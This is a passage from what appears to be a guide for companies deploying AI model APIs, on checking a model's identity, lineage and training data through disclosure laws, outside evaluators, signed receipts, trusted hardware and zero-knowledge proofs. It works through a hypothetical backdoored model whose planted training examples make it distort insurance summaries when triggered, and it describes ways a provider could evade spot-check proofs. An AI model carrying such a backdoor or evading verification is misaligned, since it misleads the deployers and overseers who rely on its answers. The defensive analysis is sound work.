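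| Indicator | Anthropic (Claude 4) | Google (Gemini 2.5) | OpenAI (o3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its data (12 indicators) | 3 points | 4 points | 1 point |
| Main licensed sources (one of those 12) | No | No | No |
| Amount of data | No | No | No |
| Mix of languages | No | No | No |
| Mix of subjects | No | No | No |
| Direct access to the data for a third party | No | No | No |
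| Enough detail to reproduce the data | No | No | No |
| Models it was derived from | Yes | No | No |
| Total score out of 100 | 46 | 41 | 35 |

The "yes" for Anthropic follows from the published totals. Seven companies earned the point for disclosing which models their own model was derived from, and Anthropic was one of only seven that earned any points in that group of indicators.

All three companies have since replaced these models. Wan and colleagues published the 2025 edition in a journal in 2026, but there seems to be no newer edition.

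The Index measures disclosure, and the scorers worked from what companies wrote. A company can earn a point by explaining that it lacks the information and naming the firm that has it. IBM's score of 95 therefore shows that IBM answers questions about its data, which is useful to a deployer, but provides almost no evidence about whether anyone tampered with that data.

### Why large developers don't lead

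Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and all scored in the middle of the Index. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a conspicuously low score but gain little from a high one. They know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose.

Developers may also have legal and commercial reasons not to disclose. Anthropic settled one copyright lawsuit over training data for $1.5 billion, and a list of sources could help future plaintiffs. Companies that spend heavily on computing may regard the details as a competitive advantage.

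The benefits of disclosure depend partly on a developer's customers. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as those that serve both businesses and consumers. A business that builds on a model takes on some of its risks, so it has more reason to ask about the data, and IBM advertises its models on this basis. Amazon also sells mainly to businesses but scored only 39.

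The incentives argument is plausible, though it rests on a pattern among five companies that have much else in common. The range of scores is stronger evidence. IBM earned all 34 points for what went into its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none, so the market neither forces companies to disclose these facts nor prevents them from doing so. But IBM may have had less to lose. It put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and a company that has spent far more on a leading model would give away more valuable information.

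### Model cards and system cards

A model card describes a model's intended uses, test results and limitations. A system card is usually longer and also covers the safeguards around the model. Wan and colleagues found that these documents generally leave out basic facts about the model, such as its size and architecture.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists three sources of training data: information publicly available on the internet, information from partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. OpenAI says it filters the data to improve quality, remove some personal information and reduce harmful content. The description names no website or partner and would fit most commercial language models. The card introduces the list with "Like OpenAI's other models", so a deployer can't use it to tell GPT-5.5's data from that of its predecessors.

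Anthropic is a little more specific in the statements quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which covers Claude 4. Its sources include data-labelling services, paid contractors, users who opted in, and data it generated internally. It says its crawler follows website owners' instructions for crawlers and doesn't collect password-protected pages. A website owner can use this information to keep the crawler out, but a deployer still doesn't know which sites it collected data from.

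System cards contain little about a model's origins but much more about tests and safeguards. The card for Claude Fable 5 disclosed limits that customers couldn't have seen in the API's responses. Deployers should therefore read the card for changes the developer makes on purpose.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose AI models, a category close to foundation models, and calls them "providers" whether or not they run the API. Article 53 of the Act requires them to publish a summary of the content used for training, adopt a copyright policy, keep technical documentation that the EU's AI Office can request, and give information to companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the last two requirements unless the model poses a "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced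 models, but they must still publish the summary.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. It covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning:

| Subject | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Base model | The name of any general-purpose model it modified, if that model was already on the EU market |
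| Amount of text | One of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion |
| Public datasets | The name of each dataset that makes up more than 3% of all the public data used for one type of content, such as text |
| Licensed data | Whether it used any, and of what type |
| Other private datasets | Their names if these are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
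| Crawled websites | The crawler's name, the collection period, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| User data | Which of its services supplied the data |
| Data generated by AI | The names of the general-purpose models that produced it, if they are on the market |

A complete summary would help the insurer trace the model's lineage. The developer of Curlew 2 would have to name the company whose published weights it fine-tuned and any commercial model it distilled. Cursor would have had to name Kimi K2.5 if it counted as the provider of a new general-purpose model under the Commission's guidelines. But a developer doesn't have to name a base model that never reached the EU market, and a company that modifies another developer's model has to summarize only the data used for the modification. If the base model went on sale in the EU before August 2025, its own summary isn't due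 until August 2027.

The summary is less informative about training content. The middle size band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a ten-thousandfold range. A developer that used 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets could avoid naming any dataset with fewer than 300 billion. That threshold is about 700,000 times the 420,000 tokens that trained models of every tested size to produce gibberish. The list of domains might include the forum where repair shops inflated their prices, but only if the forum supplied enough text to rank in the top 10%.

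The summary also would not reveal the contractor's secret examples. In the template, the developer gives a narrative description of datasets that people labelled for it, and it would in good faith describe this one as training data for claims summaries.

A company that builds on the model can obtain a second document. The European Commission's *Annex XII* requires it to cover the model's architecture, number of parameters, licence and relevant software versions, as well as "the type and provenance of data and curation methodologies". An insurer that writes its own claims software on top of Curlew 2 would probably qualify for the document. A shop that buys a finished chatbot probably wouldn't, but its vendor might. The developer can still protect trade secrets, and either a detailed list or a single sentence could satisfy "type and provenance". Because these documents are private, outside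 researchers can't compare them as easily as the public summaries.

### What the published summaries contain

The duty to publish took effect on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office couldn't enforce it until a year later. It can now impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Many large developers delayed publishing summaries of their training data. In March 2026, Tech Policy Press reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. By 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 summaries, and the running list in AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* has since reached 80. The prospect of fines probably contributed to this growth, and new models accounted for some of it.

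AIAL grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. Of the 64 it has graded, 27 got D+ or worse for usefulness, including every one from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The summary for GPT-6 Astra got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, Claude Opus 5 got C and D+, and Gemini 3 Pro got C+ and C. The small French company Pleias got A+ for both, so a developer can complete the template well. AIAL focuses particularly on whether copyright holders can use the information, so a deployer might weigh the sections differently.

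OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* shows why a completed form may be of little use. For large public datasets, OpenAI states that the training data "includes text from Common Crawl". Common Crawl, a nonprofit, regularly publishes new copies of billions of web pages, so the insurer can't tell from this statement whether a particular forum was included or whether the developer's copy predates a particular edit.

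AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that in August most developers named Common Crawl without giving the version, and none had listed the websites they crawled, although the template explicitly asks for them. Some wording left it unclear whether a company had done something or only might have. Microsoft, for instance, wrote that it "may use" a method of filtering illegal content. AIAL found similar vagueness in the section on AI-generated data, which should reveal distillation.

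The size bands also hide large differences. Maynard, who compares the summaries on a personal blog, found that Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with only three billion parameters all fell in the top band.

Some models seem to have no summary at all. AIAL's preliminary list has 46 that it believes need one, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. AIAL warns that summaries can be very hard to find, so some of the missing ones may exist. The list also includes several recent models from IBM and Writer, the two highest scorers in the 2025 Index. A company with a good record of voluntary disclosure may therefore not have published a summary for the model a deployer wants to use.

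Training-data summaries could in principle help with the dispute over distillation. Of the six Chinese companies that US agencies accused of distillation, AIAL lists summaries from only two, MiniMax and DeepSeek. It gave DeepSeek's a D+ for both transparency and usefulness. But even a complete summary would be the accused company's own account. The European Commission says the AI Office can check whether a developer filled in the template correctly, but won't check whether the developer used particular works.

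### What the Commission has asked companies

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies and mostly concerned safety and copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* describes the copyright questions as a separate set covering the training summary and other duties.

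The Commission didn't name the companies, so the number that had failed to publish a summary isn't public. A request is a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation, and receiving one doesn't mean that a company broke the law.

Deployers can also start the process themselves. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announces a confidential channel through which companies that build on a model can report its developer. If the developer of Curlew 2 refused to provide the Annex XII information, an insurer entitled to it could use the channel to complain. The AI Office may be slow to act on a single complaint, but being able to complain gives the insurer more leverage than an ordinary request to a supplier.

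### California's law and xAI's challenge

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems offered to people in the state. Developers must post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners of the data, a rough number of data points, and the collection period. They must also disclose whether they bought or licensed any data, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and whether they used synthetic (AI-generated) data.

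OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* starts with much the same categories as the GPT-5.5 system card: public data, data from partners, and information from users, trainers and researchers. It adds synthetic data and gives the size of the datasets as "trillions of tokens". This introduction describes OpenAI's systems together, so a deployer can't use it to compare two of them.

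xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. It argued that the law would take its trade secrets without compensation and force it to speak, in violation of the US Constitution. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued.

The trade-secret argument is strongest for detailed disclosures. A rival that knew which datasets xAI had found useful, and how much of each xAI used, could save a lot of experimentation. The argument is much weaker for a page as general as OpenAI's, from which a rival would learn almost nothing. But if such a page is enough to comply, the law also does little for deployers. xAI has published an EU summary for Grok 4.5, and AIAL gave it a C for both transparency and usefulness, a better usefulness grade than any OpenAI or Anthropic summary received.

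### How far the documents answer the four questions

All these documents describe a model that a developer released. They can't show that an endpoint serves that model, because a dishonest host can link to the genuine documents while running a different one. Signed records and bills of materials, covered in the next section, are meant to tie a document to particular files.

| Document | Identity | Lineage | Training content | Integrity |
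|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Names the model | Rarely | Broad categories | May disclose the developer's own safeguards |
| EU public summary | Names the versions covered | Base models and distilled models, with exceptions | Large public datasets and main websites, if the developer lists them | No |
| EU information for companies that build on the model | Architecture, size and software versions | No explicit requirement to name a base model | "Type and provenance", in as much detail as the developer gives | No |
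| California summary | No | Only whether the developer used synthetic data | Sources and rough amounts | No |

The EU summary is the best of the four for lineage, and a deployer can check part of it. Stemma, the shared-mistakes test described earlier, might link Curlew 2 to a published model. If the developer's summary names no base model, the insurer can ask about the discrepancy.

None of the documents can rule out a hidden change, and even an honest developer can be wrong about its own data, as the Pythia example suggests.

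### Outsiders with inside access

Checking these statements independently requires access to the data or to the company's internal records, which outsiders rarely get. In the 2025 Index, at most two of the 13 companies gave a third party direct access to their training data. IBM did, and Writer is the only other company whose score could include a point for such access.

The AI Office can demand information that the public doesn't see, including documentation of how a developer trained and tested its model, and it can have the model evaluated. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces rules, in force since 10 August 2026, on how developers must give the Commission access and how the Commission chooses independent experts. The office could use these powers to uncover a false summary, but confidentiality rules protect the documents it obtains, so a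 deployer might learn that a company had paid a fine without seeing the evidence.

Two developers have recently let outside evaluators work inside their companies. On 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's staff. It compared them to the examiners bank regulators station inside large banks. Unlike bank examiners, who are backed by legal powers, METR works at Anthropic by agreement.

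OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. Goodfire and Transluce specialise in studying model internals, which most of the backdoor detectors described earlier need access to.

Neither arrangement necessarily includes an audit of training data. Access like an employee's could allow METR to examine data sources, fine-tuning records and logs of who changed the weights. But employees of a large company may not see all of these, and six people could examine only a small part of them. METR is also best known for measuring what models can do and how they behave. At OpenAI, the agreed scope determines whether an assessor looks at the training pipeline.

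The companies also keep some control over publication. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Those redactions could matter a great deal for provenance, because a company would normally treat the names of its data suppliers and the details of who can alter the weights as confidential.

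A deployer that relies on one of these assessments should look for its scope, the dates of the work, the model versions it covered and any redactions. If METR reported that it had traced a model's fine-tuning data and checked who could change its weights, that would be much better evidence about hidden changes than a million more answers from the model that showed no problem. A report on the same model's hacking ability would provide almost no evidence about them, even if the evaluators had full access.

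## Hardware and cryptographic proofs of origin

METR's findings about a set of weights help the insurer only if those same weights answer its requests. Statistical tests of an endpoint can provide evidence for or against this, but they usually need a trusted reference and are never conclusive. Cryptographers and chip makers have developed methods that a provider could use to attach stronger evidence to each answer, and related tools exist for the model's files and training. These techniques prove quite different things, and each still requires the customer to trust someone.

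### Signed receipts

Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes a receipt that a provider can add to an ordinary API response. It uses digests and digital signatures, both described earlier:

1. The customer's software adds a field to the request that asks for a receipt. The field can include a random number, which helps to detect a reused receipt.
2. The provider computes one digest of the request and another of the response.
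3. It signs the two digests together and attaches the signature to the response.
4. The customer recomputes both digests and checks the signature with the provider's public key.

Chat answers often arrive in pieces. For these, the provider links the digests in a chain:

chainᵢ = SHA-256(chainᵢ₋₁ ∥ Hᵢ)

Here Hᵢ is the digest of piece i together with its position, ∥ joins two strings, and the chain starts from the digest of the request. If somebody removes, reorders or edits a piece, every later value changes and the final signature no longer matches.

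Signed receipts would prevent much of what the dishonest relays did. If the developer of Curlew 2 signed its answers, a relay that sent the insurer's letter to a cheaper model couldn't produce the developer's signature. A relay that changed one command in a genuine answer would invalidate the signature. A relay with a legitimate reason to change an answer could add its own signed record of the change. The customer can also mark the receipt as required, in which case a service that can't supply one should return an error instead of an unsigned answer.

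None of this protects the customer from a dishonest signer. Guan states that a receipt doesn't prove which weights ran or that no hidden prompt was present. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) rejects receipts as "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". This slightly understates their value. The response normally includes the model's name, so a provider that lies about the model has to sign a false statement, which a customer with other evidence of a swap could use in a contract dispute. So far AEX is only a prototype, which Guan tested on a simulated gateway, proxy and provider.

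### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is an area of a computer that the chip isolates so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read its memory or change the running program unnoticed. The chip also holds a secret key, which it uses to sign an attestation, a statement identifying the software it is running.

Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, explains how AI hosts use this. The host publishes the source code of its serving software and the digest of the finished program. The hardware signs a certificate containing the digest of the program that is running. The customer's software compares the two digests before it sends a prompt, and encrypts the prompt so that only the protected machine can read it. Public logs store the certificates, so an auditor can later check what ran on a given day.

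Hosts sell this mainly as a privacy feature. It can also prove model identity if the attested program checks the digest of the weights and refuses to load any others. The insurer would then know that the genuine Curlew 2 file had produced its summaries, at the advertised precision. The model would also run at close to its normal speed, which is this method's main advantage over the mathematical proofs discussed below.

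But the insurer would have to trust the chip maker, which Song says includes trusting its root keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to side channels (clues such as timing that leak secrets). The insurer may also have to trust the cloud company. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* sketches a design in which only a small loader program handles decrypted data. A security chip measures each stage of the boot process, and a key server releases the decryption keys only if the final digest matches code that Anthropic has reviewed. Because the technology for sharing encrypted memory between a server and its AI chips is still immature, Anthropic would rely on its cloud companies for physical security and for the hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines. The design is meant to protect customers' data and Claude's weights from theft, and Anthropic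 describes it as early research that may not lead to a product.

Somebody also has to check the attested code for mistakes. In November 2026, attackers broke into two hosts that use trusted hardware, Phala and NEAR AI. Phala's breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. NEAR AI served models with SGLang, an open-source program, and had never set the password for SGLang's administrative functions. An attacker reached those functions through a bug in NEAR AI's own proxy and ran malicious code. NEAR AI's hardware worked correctly throughout, but the program it certified had a security hole.

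Outside reviewers nearly prevented the second attack. The company teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, had reported the missing password in August but missed the other two steps the attacker needed. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's, also missed a flaw that could have let an insider at Venice, another private host, read encrypted answers. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services. The incidents mostly involved stolen or exposed data, but someone who can run code inside the protected machine can presumably also alter the answers.

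### FlashProve

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider convince a customer that it carried out a computation correctly, without revealing the weights or requiring the customer to trust the chip maker.

The idea depends on checking being much cheaper than computing. Suppose a provider claims that C is the product of two matrices (grids of numbers) A and B, each with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns. Repeating the work in the usual way takes 125 billion multiplications. The customer can instead pick a random column of numbers r and check whether

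A(Br) = Cr

This check of whether C is the product of matrices A and B takes 75 million multiplications, and a wrong C would almost certainly fail. Language models spend most of their time multiplying matrices. A real proof system needs a lot more machinery, because the customer isn't allowed to see A and B, but it also relies on checking a result being less work than computing it.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) announced FlashProve, an open-source prototype that Anthropic built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. It works in three steps:

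1. **Commitment.** The provider publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties it to one exact set of weights without revealing them. Computing it takes about 39 minutes per model and covers roughly 16 million requests.
2. **Proof.** After the model has answered, the provider goes back over the prompt and the answer and produces a proof that the committed weights generated those tokens. Hash functions supply the random challenges that a customer would otherwise have to send, so the two sides don't need to exchange messages.
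3. **Check.** The customer's software takes the commitment, the text and the proof, and accepts or rejects. It needs neither a GPU nor the weights.

Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Maverick uses only about 17 billion of them for any one token, and the cost of proving depends on this smaller number. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, give these figures for a single H100, a data-centre GPU:

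| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Proving speed, 24 requests at once | 111 tokens a second |
| Proving speed, one request | 17 tokens a second |
| GPU time compared with normal serving | About 72 times, or 94 times against a server at its heaviest tested load |
| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check it | 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads, 21 seconds on one |
| Customer's download per commitment | 6.5 MB |

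*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reported about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, already 20 to 60 times faster than earlier systems. FlashProve reaches more than 6,000 a minute on a much larger model, though the two teams' hardware may differ.

Checking proofs is manageable for the customer. If the insurer checked all of its 100,000 letters a year, it would download about 1.9 terabytes of proofs and use one CPU thread for 24 days. The obstacle is generating the proofs, which would add at least $72 to every dollar the provider normally spends on GPU time. Proving a random one in 1,000 answers would add only about 7% to the normal GPU cost. If a provider sent 10% of requests to a cheaper model, 44 randomly chosen proofs would reveal the substitution with 99% probability, as long as the provider couldn't predict which answers the customer would challenge.

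FlashProve isn't yet suitable for a commercial service. It accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, so a short claim letter might fit, but not an attached medical report. Anthropic also measured it on 4-bit weights, while many customers want higher precision.

A deeper limit is that proof systems need exact arithmetic, while GPUs run models in floating-point numbers and round after every step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. FlashProve therefore proves an integer version of the model. Song points out that the GPU version diverges from the integer version over long texts and can pick a different token when two are nearly tied. An honest provider might then be unable to prove its own answer. It could avoid this by serving the integer version to everybody, but that would mean changing the product to make its answers provable.

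The proof software could also contain mistakes. The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that a false proof has a negligible chance of passing. It also wrote one verifier in Lean and a faster one in C++, and the two agreed on every test. But Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match.

A commitment identifies a set of weights but not the model's name, so the insurer has to trust the developer, or someone who has inspected the weights, to say which commitment belongs to Curlew 2. An outside evaluator could help by publishing its results with the commitment of the model it tested. The insurer would then know that the weights used to answer its letters were the ones evaluated, which it can't learn from an evaluation report today.

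*AViD Workshop 2026*, an overview on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that verifiable inference would also help a developer detect insiders who tamper with its model during deployment. Anthropic describes FlashProve as "intermediate progress", as does Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian news report, neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy it.

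### FlashProve-Next

Song, an independent researcher, tries to avoid both the overhead and the integer version by checking only samples of the real computation. The provider commits to the weights it actually serves, along with their precision, the hidden prompts and the rule for choosing tokens. It then serves customers as usual while recording intermediate results. After each answer, it commits to the record, and a hash of that commitment selects random blocks of the computation. The proof shows that each selected block is correct to within normal rounding error.

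The commitment includes the hidden prompts, so the proof covers more than the model's identity. If an employee secretly edited a system prompt, as someone at xAI did with Grok, the provider could not prove where its answers came from unless it published a new commitment.

The weakness is in the threshold. Let σ be the share of the computation that has to be wrong before the scheme guarantees to catch it. A provider that reaches this share escapes k random samples with probability

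(1 − σ)^k

With σ = 0.5 and k = 105, that is 2^-105. Song assumes a determined cheat who can retry up to 2^64 times, which still leaves a total chance of at most 2^64 × 2^-105 = 2^-41. The scheme samples three groups of operations separately, so it needs 3 × 105 = 315 samples. A stricter threshold needs more:

| Threshold σ | Samples | Proving cost compared with the default |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (default) | 315 | 1 |
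| 0.3 | 615 | 1.95 times |
| 0.2 | 981 | 3.1 times |
| 0.1 | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

At the default setting, a provider can skip just under half of the computation in each group, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every answer, and its proofs will still pass. Song argues that real cheating is much cruder. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes every block wrong. Quantizing all the matrix multiplications made 68% of the blocks wrong on a simple count, and all of them under the scheme's stricter accounting. A provider that took 49% of its tokens from another model would have to keep both models loaded and would save less than half the cost.

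This works well against a provider that wants to save money, but not against one that wants to change what an answer says. A provider that runs the full computation and then alters a single shell command has changed only a few tokens, and Song explicitly excludes such small tampering from the guarantee. Song also describes a trick that should pass the default check while skipping about 70% of the work of reading the prompt. It sets the model's intermediate results for the prompt to zero partway through, so everything afterwards is consistent and only about 4% of the computation counts as wrong. Song considers this too exotic to defend against, and nobody has measured how badly it would damage the answers.

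In tests on five models, the tolerance for rounding errors never caused an honest computation to be rejected across some 3.8 million blocks and rows. Proofs are still slow. One for Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds of GPU time with 153 samples, a setting that needs less computation but relies on an outside source of randomness. The published test on a 30-billion-parameter model covers only one part of the scheme and uses public weights. It is therefore unclear whether spot checks will need less computation than FlashProve on a large model.

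### Signed weights and bills of materials

The simplest way to record where a model's weights came from is to sign the files. The developer computes a digest of every file in the model, lists the digests in a manifest, and signs the manifest. Anyone who downloads the model can recompute the digests and check the signature. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a free tool for this, with help from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. The tool can tie a signature to an identity, such as an email address, and record it in a public log, where a developer can notice a signature it didn't make.

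After the break-in at Hugging Face, someone who had downloaded a signed model could have checked it against the developer's key without waiting for Hugging Face to finish its investigation. But a signature only shows that the file hasn't changed since somebody with the key signed it. The attackers who published malicious versions of LiteLLM seem to have used stolen release credentials. If a developer keeps its signing key in the same system as its release credentials, an intruder there can also sign a tampered model. Signatures help API customers less than people who download models, because API customers never receive a file to check.

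A bill of materials lists what a product contains. Software companies have used them for years to find out which of their programs include a library with a newly discovered flaw. Two standard formats now cover AI models:

| Format | Published by | What it can record about a model |
|---|---|---|
| SPDX, from version 3.0 (2024) | Linux Foundation | The datasets used for training and testing, how somebody collected and processed them, their known biases, the model's type and limitations |
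| CycloneDX, from version 1.5 (2023) | OWASP, a software security foundation | The model's architecture, its datasets, its test results, and its "ancestors", meaning the components it derives from |

Both are machine-readable and can include digests, so a bill can refer to one exact file instead of a name. A complete bill for Curlew 2 would name the published model it started from and the contractor's dataset. If somebody later found that the dataset was poisoned, every company with a bill listing it could identify the affected models within minutes.

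The developer writes the bill, though, and neither format requires every field to be filled in. Software that validates a bill checks the form of the entries, not whether they are true. A signature on the bill proves who made the statement, which is useful in a dispute, but it doesn't prove that the statement is correct. The developers of Pythia could have signed their mistaken description of pythia-2.8b-deduped in good faith.

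### Proofs of training

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud asked how a developer could prove that it had trained a model on the data it declared. They called such a procedure a proof of training data. The developer gives a verifier a transcript of the training run, including the data in order, the code, the settings and copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier can then run several checks.

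The verifier can choose a stretch of training between two saved copies, run it again, and see whether it arrives at nearly the same weights. This is reliable but takes a lot of compute. Another check takes less. A model temporarily fits the examples it has just seen unusually well, so if the developer claims to have used certain documents just before saving a copy, that copy should predict them better than the verifier would expect from earlier copies. The developer also commits in advance to the random numbers it will use. This would make it harder to plant the white-box backdoor described earlier, which depends on choosing those numbers.

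The cheap check is good at showing that the developer used its declared data. It is much weaker at finding a few examples that nobody declared, and for those the verifier has to rerun the right stretch. Suppose a developer secretly used other data in 100 of a million training steps, and the verifier reruns 10,000 steps chosen at random. The probability of missing all 100 is about

(1 − 100/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

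The verifier also gets to see the data and the weights, which a commercial developer will rarely accept from anyone outside the company.

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove that last difficulty, but they are far from ready for pretraining. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang review existing systems. One proves the training of image networks with tens of millions of parameters. Another, VeriLoRA, proves LoRA fine-tuning of models with up to 13 billion parameters and takes about 250 seconds per training step. A short run of 1,000 steps would take almost three days to prove, which a company with a sensitive application might well accept. Like FlashProve, both systems use exact arithmetic instead of the GPU's own.

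For pretraining, an estimate they cite puts the cost of a proof at about 500,000 times the cost of the training. A $100 million run would need $50 trillion of proofs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a different design could bring the developer's extra cost down to between 2% and 10%. Before training starts, the developer would publish

h = H(H(architecture) ∥ root(data) ∥ root(w₀))

where H is a hash function, w₀ is the set of starting weights, and a root is a single digest that stands for a large collection. With a root, the developer can later prove that a document belongs to the collection without showing the rest. During training, devices on the network would record digests of the traffic between machines, and the developer would publish digests of its intermediate results. An auditor could then pick any step, and the developer would have to prove in zero knowledge that the committed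 data and weights led to what the devices recorded.

Nobody has built this yet, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a proof of concept would take about three years. They list 13 unsolved problems. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Many current models use one or more of these. Spot checks would also remain weak when only a few steps are dishonest.

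### A valid proof from a poisoned model

The backdoor would still work even if all these techniques were perfect and the developer of Curlew 2 used every one of them. If the insurer sent a letter containing the contractor's reference code, it would receive a summary that left out the claimant's earlier claims, together with a valid proof that the committed weights produced the summary. The contractor's examples had changed the weights before the developer committed to them, so the proof would show only that the backdoored weights ran unaltered.

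The insurer then checks the training records. The signed bill of materials lists the contractor's dataset, with the correct name and digest, and the crawl that contains the repair shops' forum. A perfect proof of training confirms that the developer trained Curlew 2 on exactly these files. The records are accurate, but none of these checks involves reading the examples to judge their quality. The developer could also prove that every document passed a filter, but that proof would not help the filter catch fluent poison, which the filters in the poisoning experiments often missed.

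Proofs do make other people's checks more useful. Once someone discovers the contractor's examples, the digest of that dataset identifies each model trained on it, and the insurer's stored proofs show which summaries came from the affected weights. Without the proofs, the insurer might have to rely on the provider's word about which version answered in March. Similarly, if an auditor scans the weights behind a commitment for backdoors, the findings apply to every answer with a valid proof for that commitment, although any backdoor the scan missed could still affect those answers.

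### What is in use now

| Technique | What it proves | Whom the customer still trusts | Use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed receipt (AEX) | That the signer issued this answer to this request | The signer | Prototype |
| Trusted hardware | Which software ran, and which weights if the software checks them | The chip maker, the code's reviewers, sometimes the cloud company | On sale from a few hosts |
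| FlashProve | That the committed weights, in integer form, wrote the answer | Whoever links the commitment to a model's name, and the verifier's code | Research release |
| FlashProve-Next | That at least about half of the computation and the tokens were right, by default | The same | Research release |
| Signed weights | That the files haven't changed since signing | The signer and the security of its key | In use for downloadable models |
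| Bill of materials | Who made a statement about the contents, if signed | The developer's honesty and records | Standard formats, voluntary for most models |
| Proof of training | That the declared data and procedure produced the weights | Whoever judges the data | Small experiments |

Trusted hardware is the only technique customers can buy today to learn what served an individual answer, and the market for it is small. Phala, NEAR AI and Venice sell it as a way to keep prompts private. Miller estimates that such hosts carry at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens OpenRouter handles each day. Phala handled 40 to 75 billion of those daily tokens until OpenRouter cut it off on 11 November. OpenAI said the same month that it was testing private inference. Customers using such a service to confirm a model's identity should check whether the attestation covers the weights, since a host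 can keep prompts private while running the wrong model.

Model signing has spread further among companies that publish weights. NVIDIA, for example, signs the models in its NGC catalogue. At least one start-up is working on zero-knowledge proofs. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Attestable announced $20 million of seed funding in August 2026 and described practical proofs of inference as a solved problem. The company's own benchmarks were alpha results on a single H100, with a limit of 16,000 tokens and integer arithmetic for the matrix multiplications. None of the largest developers appears to offer such proofs with its standard API, so an insurer that buys Curlew 2 through a standard API would still receive a model name with no way to check it.

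## What to ask and test before relying on a model API

Before signing a contract, the insurer can send the provider its questions in writing. A written answer is useful even if the insurer can't verify it, because a false answer gives the insurer grounds for a claim if the truth comes out later.

### Four questions to send

| Subject | Question to send | Best answer available today | Weakest acceptable answer | If there is no answer |
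|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | "Which model, version and precision will answer us, which company runs it, and when might you use another model or add a prompt?" | A fixed model ID, a list of all fallbacks and added prompts, and a hardware attestation that covers the weights | A fixed model ID, and a field in each response naming the model that produced it | Compare the endpoint with the developer's own API, or buy from the developer |
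| Lineage | "Which models did you start from, and whose outputs did you train on, at any stage?" | A signed bill of materials with the names and digests of base models, and the names of any teacher models | A written statement naming the base model, or confirming that the developer pretrained its own | Run a query-based lineage test against likely parents; pick another model if a licence or a company ban depends on the answer |
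| Training content | "What data went into each stage, including fine-tuning, who supplied or labelled it, and how did you check it for tampering?" | Named datasets and suppliers, with an outside evaluator's review | A summary for this exact version, with the main sources and the checks | Test the model on your own subject, and have people check any facts that matter |
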